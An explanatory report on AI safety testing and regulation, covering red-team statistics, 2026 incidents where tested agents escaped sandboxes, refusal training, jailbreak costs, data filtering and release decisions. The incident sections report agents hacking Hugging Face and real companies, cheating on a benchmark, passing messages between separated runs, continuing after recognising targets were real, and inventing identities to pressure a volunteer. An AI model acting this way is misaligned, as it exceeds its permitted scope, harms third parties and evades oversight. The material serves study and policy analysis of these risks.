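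Lowering the bound soon becomes expensive. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a failure. UK AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost $30,000 and 3 million would cost $30 million.

#### When the bound is too low

The formula holds only if the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With a judge that catches 80%, the bound after 3,000 attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

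Dependence between attempts usually matters more. If testers write 100 attacks and try 30 rewordings of each, they have made 3,000 attempts. But if the rewordings of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, they have in effect made only 100 independent attempts, and the bound is closer to 3%.

The largest problem is that real attackers look for requests that work, learn from each refusal and share their successes, so their requests are not a random sample. A weakness that affects one request in 10,000 looks negligible as an average, but anyone who finds that request can repeat it as often as they like. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

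Spelda and Stritecky argue more generally that no finite set of tests can guarantee safety. They draw on software engineering, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with its decision points. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion paths. Testers therefore run a sample and infer the rest by assuming how errors are distributed among the untested cases, but nobody knows that distribution for a language model.

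#### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can learn more from the same number of tests by estimating how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful response. They then applied extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, to the highest of these probabilities to predict how high the worst case would be among many more prompts.

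The worst cases grew predictably as the number of prompts increased. The method could forecast several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished a prompt with a 1% chance of failure from one with almost none.

These forecasts work for ordinary growth in use, where later requests resemble the ones in the test. They are much less reliable when an attacker invents a kind of request that the test did not include. A provider can use them to decide whether a clean result is good enough for wide release, but it should report the strength of the attackers separately.

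### Keeping the test contained

Tests of hacking ability usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, models being tested at several companies reached real systems anyway. Some exploited flaws in the sandbox, while others used an internet connection left open.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious escape. During training in May and June, AI agents found that they could misuse an internal service for installing software to reach the internet and leave messages for agents in other runs, which were supposed to be separate. One internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who responded when the service went down in early July did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking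 tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

Over the next few days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. They obtained credentials and limited private data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a security alert finally led the company to investigate. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

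The design of the test contributed to the escape. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they continued because the public version of the scoring software also checked how a model had found the answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

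The messages also undermined any statistical reading of the results, because agents shared their discoveries and runs that the evaluators had planned as separate became parts of one attack. A low failure rate in isolated runs would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards or its monitoring of written reasoning to these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

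#### The tests run by Irregular

Most of the other incidents involved Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking tests for several AI developers. Environments that the developers thought were sealed had internet access. In one scenario, a fictional target's name also matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had checked the name but missed the little-known site. The company says the problem came from a single scenario, although Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios.

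Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
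- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, so Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later revised that view. Anthropic (2026) found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The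 research model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it continued in most replays.

The second investigation also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. The episode shows why a clean result depends on what the search covers.

Irregular also ran the tests at OpenAI, Meta and Google in which models reached real companies:

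- **OpenAI:** a model exploited a basic weakness in the real website that matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for the same site (OpenAI (2026)).
- **Meta:** Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports the company's confirmation that one of its models had hacked another business. According to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it changed the victim's internal systems.
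- **Google:** Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in public, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that the company was real.

Google's incidents became public only in September. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, which was more than two months after the break-ins. Anthropic had managed to reach two victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

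According to Irregular, these failures occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a team that ran 3,000 simulations would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and it would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Monitoring is also difficult because a hacking test consists largely of behaviour that a normal security system would flag.

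#### The British incident

The internet connection in the UK AISI incident described in the previous section was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused.

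The other five models produced no such actions in their 44 runs. That is weak evidence in their favour, since each model had only about nine runs. After nine clean runs, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is still 28%.

Faulty instructions in some runs had led the model to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. UK AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. The institute's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

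#### What changed afterwards

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Evaluators first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, and report any way out.
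- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- Prompts state which targets and actions are allowed. They phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens, ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope and alerts a person.

Anthropic also installed a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the earlier incidents, but an offline monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Evaluators should therefore monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning.

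OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. UK AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time. METR (2026) searched its own evaluations and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

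Tighter containment makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that removing internet access can defeat the purpose of a test. The EU's Code calls for results that hold outside the laboratory, so a provider that disconnects everything must account for the effect on its scores. A limited connection to approved sites, with live monitoring, would preserve some realism. Where even that is too dangerous, the provider should record that the test may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

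### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could be valuable, but argued that offering it as an answer to every possible risk came close to theatre, because the term covered such different activities. Majumdar and colleagues add that the exercise becomes "performative" when a company has no process for fixing the problems found.

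Spelda and Stritecky go further, arguing that companies cannot close the gap between what their tests can show and the safety that governments want, so they use visible security practices to manage public unease. On this view, announcements about testing make safety claims acceptable even though the tests do not justify them. Their argument concerns how red-teaming functions in public debate, and it could be right even if the testers are skilled and sincere.

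As a remedy, Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, who all worked on the 2024 paper, later proposed with other researchers in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming be treated as a branch of cybersecurity, with its rules of engagement, realistic attackers and established ways of disclosing weaknesses. Others object that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that borrowed rules could hold back a young field, so they would prefer separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers disregard the distinction between AI and ordinary software.

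The incidents of 2026 support Sinha and colleagues on this point. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would have missed all the weaknesses, which lay in a software service, a network setting, a company name and tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

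The incidents fit less well with the charge that testing is theatre. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A company that tested only for show would be unlikely to choose such a disruptive response. But the incidents were discovered through security alarms and searches of old transcripts, and nothing in the test scores had pointed to them beforehand.

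An auditor can apply the criterion that Majumdar and colleagues propose to a particular exercise by asking what happened to each finding. Article 55 supports this approach, since it requires adversarial testing with a view to "identifying and mitigating" systemic risks. A provider that can produce a list of successful attacks, but no record of repairs and retests, has not documented the mitigation.

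## Training the model to refuse and checking that safeguards hold

Once testers find a way to get dangerous help from a model, the provider has to block it. It can train the model to refuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. EU rules leave this choice to the provider but require the safeguards to withstand attack. China's standard instead sets minimum refusal rates.

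### From a written policy to a refusal

To train a model to refuse, a provider starts with a written policy. The policy might say that the model should explain how vaccines work but should not help anyone make a virus more contagious. Staff or contractors write prompts for both kinds of request, and the provider uses their example answers and rankings for RLHF. Some companies also train on the policy itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

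Training can convey the policy imperfectly. The policy rarely settles hard cases, such as a question about why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another, and if raters disagree about these, the model learns to refuse inconsistently. The model can also learn to refuse too often if raters mark down harmful answers but not needless refusals, because refusing is then the safest way to score well. It starts turning away students and doctors. The training examples therefore need to include plenty of requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer.

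Refusal training changes only what a model tends to do, so providers usually add filters. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer. Each filter is typically a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be dangerous. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on those examples. A filter may stop an answer the main model should not have given, and the provider can update the filter without retraining the main model.

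### What the law requires at each stage

Measure 5.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. Robustness depends partly on how the provider releases the model. The measure lists eight example safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access to it in stages. None is compulsory, so a provider that did no refusal training could still comply if its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

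The Code is stricter about disclosure. Before release, a provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that specifies how the model is meant to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The report must also describe every safeguard and its limitations. Samwald and colleagues give an example of such a limitation, which is that training on bad behaviour can make later instances of it harder to identify. The AI Office can then check the model against the provider's list of refusal topics, but a danger missing from the list is harder to catch.

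Article 55, the Code, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not prescribe RLHF by name. The state laws mention reinforcement learning only in their rules for counting training computation, and they leave the choice of safeguards to the provider. This avoids tying companies to a method that may soon be out of date. It also means that a regulator has to judge whether the safeguards work, rather than simply check whether the provider used the right method.

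The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 regulates more of the process.

| Stage | EU Code of Practice | China's GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Report the model's principles, refusal topics and system prompt | Refuse "obviously extreme" questions and those that clearly invite illegal content; answer all others |
| Training data | Filtering and cleaning are examples of safeguards | Filter all data; reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
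| Examples and ratings | No specific rule | Train and assess the people who label data; have a second person review every safety label |
| Refusal training | An example of a safeguard | Further training on safety examples is one option |
| Filters | An example of a safeguard | Detect harmful inputs and suspend users who persist |
| Proof that it works | Test with state-of-the-art methods, including under attack | Meet fixed rates on banks of test questions |

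The Chinese standard names reinforcement learning as one way to improve a model when monitoring reveals a safety problem. It does not specify human feedback, and it allows other methods.

### China's refusal quotas

The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its quotas come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Both documents support the security assessments under China's interim measures on generative AI.

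The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions to test the content of the model's answers, covering 31 listed risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more on each of 17 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse

Testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Testers also draw at least 1,000 questions from the content bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

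The limit on over-refusal is the most useful part of this design. Without it, a model could reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. The bank of questions the model should answer covers China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive subject. The EU's Code sets no numerical limit on wrongful refusals, though one of its recitals encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

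The quotas measure how a model responds to a known set of questions, and an average over that set can hide a serious gap. In a refusal bank of the minimum size, a risk with 20 questions makes up 4% of the total, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12 questions on that risk. A model could answer all 12 instead of refusing and still pass if it made no more than three mistakes elsewhere. Every mistake also counts the same, whether the model repeats an insult or gives instructions that could injure someone.

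Providers write their own test questions, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. More importantly, the refusal test does not require testers to adapt their questions when the model refuses. The standard has a separate provision for providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but it sets no rate at which models must resist them. A model could refuse 99% of plainly worded questions and still fail against a jailbreak that anyone can find online.

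The list of risks reflects different priorities from the EU's. It starts with content that violates "socialist core values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of individual rights. Under the 2024 document, providers were to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but such weapons are not among the 31 risks in either document. Passing the test therefore provides little evidence about the dangers that Article 55 mainly addresses.

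The legal weight of the quotas has also shifted. In 2024 the 95% and 5% refusal rates were in the main text. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% rate for acceptable content there but moves the refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference". Under the appendix, a model still complies only if it meets all the expected results. According to an editorial note in the English translation, it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

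### What Appendix 3.3 asks testers to establish

China measures how often a model refuses, while Appendix 3.3 of the EU's Code requires a provider to test a safeguard more broadly and deeply the more it relies on that safeguard to call a risk acceptable. If tests show that a model has little ability in biology, its biology filter needs only modest testing. If the model is past a dangerous capability tier and the provider wants to release it because the filter will block misuse, the filter needs more thorough testing, since most of the case for release depends on it.

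Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them or could do so, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A safeguard can weaken even when the model stays the same, because a jailbreak that took an expert a day to find may take everyone else a few minutes to use once someone posts it. If a provider has reason to think that weaker safeguards have materially undermined its framework, the Code requires it to reassess the framework without waiting for the yearly review.

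The Code never defines "sufficiently robust" for jailbreaks, but for theft of a model's weights, providers must plan for attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A provider could set a similar target for jailbreaks by stating how much skill, time and money an attacker in its risk scenario would have, then testing whether the safeguards withstand such an attacker. Several recent studies measure robustness in this way.

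### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI stated that it had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. The forbidden information it obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

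UK AISI found that the effort needed to break safeguards rose sharply between two leading systems released six months apart. It tested both with requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute attributes the increase to added layers of protection, including better refusal training and live monitoring, and to faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers reported. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

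That improvement did not extend to all kinds of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most effort into biology, and some of their filters cover nothing else. UK AISI also found gaps within a single category, where models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A provider that tests its biology safeguards thoroughly and reports a single robustness figure would therefore mislead readers about its other safeguards.

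Protection against hacking requests appears to have improved since the earlier tests. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies and his team at the institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests used different models and requests.

The hours of expert work needed to break a safeguard may become a less reliable measure of its strength as attackers automate. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs money for computation more than skill.

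#### The price of a jailbreak

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with the same tools as its researchers would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. The researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking.

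| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably more than $14,000 |

The lone attacker in Amazon's weapons scenarios has $7,500 to spend. That would easily cover the search against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but probably not against the other two models with this method. A determined attacker can also switch from a model that refuses to one that does not, so strong safeguards at two companies protect the public less than their individual results suggest.

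These costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and describes the results as a floor rather than a certificate of safety. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with the fact that UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025, since the institute used experts who could adapt.

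FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, often one that a rival was already using. The Code asks providers to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so a company whose model's safeguards can be broken for $58 would find it hard to argue that nothing better was available.

#### Competitions and bounties

Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a company or institute can hire. In a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, but that was more than 60,000, and participants got every agent to break its rules at least once.

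The competition data also show that providers cannot rely on greater capability alone to make a model more resistant to attack. UK AISI compared the agents' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and found that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

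In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The Code lists bounties as an example of monitoring after release. Anthropic used one to test an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours on the test without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public, a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

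A bounty's result depends on the prize, the rules and who takes part, so a bounty that turns up no jailbreaks is weak evidence that safeguards hold. Bounties are useful in practice because they help the company learn of problems and fix them sooner. Providers have good reason to want early warning, since a reported jailbreak led to the US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

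### What a filter does to ten million requests

Like the AI judges in red-team exercises, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous. The filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. For 10 million requests, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
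| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 9.95 million | 9,999,900 |

Only about one flagged request in 500 is dangerous. If the filter blocks everything it flags, roughly 50,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If people instead review each flagged request for five minutes, the work takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years for one full-time reviewer. The assumed rate of false alarms is realistic, since Anthropic reported that its improved classifiers raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

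Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous requests through. A common alternative is to send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate filter. Suppose this second filter flags 90% of the dangerous requests it receives and clears 98% of the harmless ones. About 86 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests remain, so about one in 13 is dangerous, and reviewers can check them all in about 90 hours. However, the system now misses about 14 dangerous requests instead of five.

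Refusal training adds another layer. If the model refuses 90% of the dangerous requests that the original filter misses, the number getting through falls from five in each batch of 10 million to about one in every two batches. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a jailbreak may be designed to defeat both at once. Testers should therefore attack the complete system as well as each layer, and should not multiply the separate failure rates unless they have checked that the failures are independent.

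#### Looking at the user instead of the request

The 95% figure applies to a single request. An attacker who made 20 attempts would probably get past the filter at least once, but would also set off about 19 alarms, so a provider that tracks alarms by account has a good chance of noticing.

TC260's 2024 document made this a rule in China by requiring measures such as suspending the service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. With the filter in the example, there is an 86% chance that an attacker's first three requests all set off alarms (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An ordinary user's chance of three false alarms in a row is about one in 8 million. The 2025 standard replaced the fixed numbers with thresholds that providers set and announce themselves.

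False alarms tend to cluster among certain users. A virologist who asks one question that triggers the filter will probably ask many more like it, and may look more suspicious than an attacker who spreads requests over several accounts. Automatic account suspensions would most affect the experts who have the most use for the model. Providers can reduce this problem by verifying these experts and giving them separate access.

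A provider that reports only the share of dangerous requests its filter catches does not give the AI Office enough information to judge the filter. The office would also need the rate of false alarms, an estimate of how common dangerous requests are, and an account of what happens to a request after the filter flags it.

### When anyone can download the weights

All these protections depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, users can run their own copies without account monitoring or the filters, which are separate software. They can also train the refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can undo current defences of this kind. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed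 ones.

These defences fail so quickly because the underlying knowledge remains in the model. The provider cannot fix downloaded copies afterwards, since updates do not reach them. The Code allows for withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks are unacceptable, but withdrawing an open-weight model only stops new downloads from the provider.

The provider can still decide what the model learns in the first place. If the training data contain little about a dangerous subject, an attacker has much less to recover.

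#### How data filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their data filter had two stages, for the same reason as the request filters above. Software first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

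The researchers trained a comparison model on unfiltered data, then tried to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge by training them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

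This is the strongest evidence so far for a safeguard that still works after the model is published, but the models were far smaller than frontier models and were not trained to compete with the best models of their size. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge mainly by using a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy. A larger model might use the general biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed.

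Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with that problem. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied information.

Anthropic's results with its own models were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the model lost 33% of its advantage over random guessing, while its useful abilities remained. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a model that had scored 40% would drop to 35%.

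#### Models trained on biological data

Filtering appears less durable in biological design models trained on genetic or protein sequences. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. But those genomes are public, so people can add them back through further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of these models but does not prevent it, and warns that AI coding agents can help people remove such safeguards.

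Two sets of tests support that conclusion. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may contain some dangerous signals from the start. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand further training.

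The difference may arise because a specialised model can regain what it lost from a small set of sequences, while a language model has to relearn a subject from a large body of text. Whatever the reason, a provider cannot assume that the durability measured in *Deep Ignorance* applies to other kinds of model.

#### What this means for an open-weight release

Measure 5.1 mentions retraining attacks and makes the required robustness depend on how the provider distributes the model. Refusal training alone is therefore very unlikely to satisfy the measure for an open-weight model that has reached a dangerous tier. For a hosted model, the same refusal training might be adequate as one of several layers of safeguards.

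The UK AI Security Institute's researchers consider training-data filtering and audits with full access to the model the most important measures for open-weight models. Full access lets testers measure what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it. Testers should also give the model a search tool, since filtering does not prevent it from using information it retrieves. If the retrained model exceeds the provider's risk tier, the provider would need to keep the weights private or show that some other safeguard would still work after their release.

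Those who publish weights argue that openness lets more people study a model and find its faults, and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. The institute accepts these benefits. A new open model also adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one, though this argument is weakest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability.

Open-weight models soon catch up with each advance in closed ones. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore give defenders time, for instance to repair vulnerable software, before people can get the same ability without safeguards. How much time depends on how soon another company reaches that ability and whether it publishes the weights.

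## Deciding on release and limiting access

Once a provider has tested a model and its safeguards, it must decide whether to release the model, in what form and to whom. Under the EU's Code of Practice, that decision depends on the test results. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not forbid releasing a dangerous model, but if a large provider promises in its safety framework to hold such a model back, the state can enforce that promise.

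### From a test result to a decision

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code, available from the European Commission, set out the procedure:

1. The provider compares the results for each risk with the risk tiers in its framework.
2. It adds a safety margin, in case the results understate the danger.
3. It determines whether each risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is.
4. If so, it may proceed. If not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

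A provider can still release a model that reaches a tier if it applies the stronger safeguards it assigned to that tier and the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as placing it on the market, so an unacceptable risk could oblige a provider to pause training or stop its own staff from using the model. It also applies when the provider can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

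The margin must allow for under-elicitation, later gains in ability and failing safeguards. Samwald and colleagues also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which providers can use as a starting point. For example, if outside researchers regularly got more out of a company's earlier models than its own testers did, the company can use the size of that gap to help set the margin.

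The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how much risk is acceptable. Two providers with the same test score can therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply, as long as each can justify its criteria.

### A worked decision just below a tier

Suppose a provider's framework uses METR's eight-hour tier for cyber offence, and in testing its new model succeeds half the time on five-hour challenges. The model then appears to be below the tier.

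The provider then works out its margin. Outside researchers got its previous model to complete tasks 40% longer than its own testers had managed. The provider also expects better tools to add another 30% before the next full assessment:

5 × 1.4 × 1.3 = 9.1 hours

With the margin applied, the model is above the eight-hour tier, so the provider must treat it as having reached it. The same applies to any model that scores above about 4.4 hours (8 ÷ 1.82). A model that scored three hours would stay below the tier, at about 5.5 hours with the margin.

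The provider then assesses whether the safeguards are strong enough. Its risk scenario assumes an attacker with $7,500 to spend. Because attacks tend to get cheaper, the provider requires its filters to withstand an attacker with twice that budget, or $15,000. Its testers find a universal jailbreak for $9,000, so the filters fail, though they would have passed without the added margin.

The provider cannot yet release the model to the public. It judges that the risk would be acceptable if it gave access only to vetted security teams and monitored their accounts, so it releases the model to them first and retrains the filters. In the second round of tests, the cheapest jailbreak costs $20,000. The provider then releases a filtered version to the public but keeps the weights private.

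Before each release, the provider must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in its Model Report. The report must justify the margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Here, one such condition would be a jailbreak that cost less than $15,000. A provider that has written this down will find it harder to dismiss such a jailbreak later. The report must also explain how the provider made the decision, and whether outside evaluators, governments or others influenced it.

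The calculation is reliable only if its estimates are. If the provider had used a 10% margin for missed ability instead of 40%, the result would have been about 7.2 hours and the model would have stayed below the tier. An auditor should therefore examine the evidence for the margin as closely as the test score.

### Ways of limiting access

Capability gating means making access depend on a model's abilities and safeguards. The Code's optional examples include limiting access to vetted users, widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. Companies have mostly decided for themselves which form of gating to use.

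#### Vetted users

In the best-known case, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in capabilities, as it explained in the model's system card, a document describing a model and its tests. Instead, on 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said the aim was to give defenders "a head start". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

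No law required this restriction, and neither did Anthropic's own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a passage of the system card quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Commenters disagreed about whether the policy had failed or was not meant to control this kind of danger. Either way, a law that only enforces a provider's own framework would not have prevented a general release of Mythos Preview.

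The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a capable model changed its latest risk report, but it left the more important decision, who could use the model, to the company's discretion. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish the required discussion on time.

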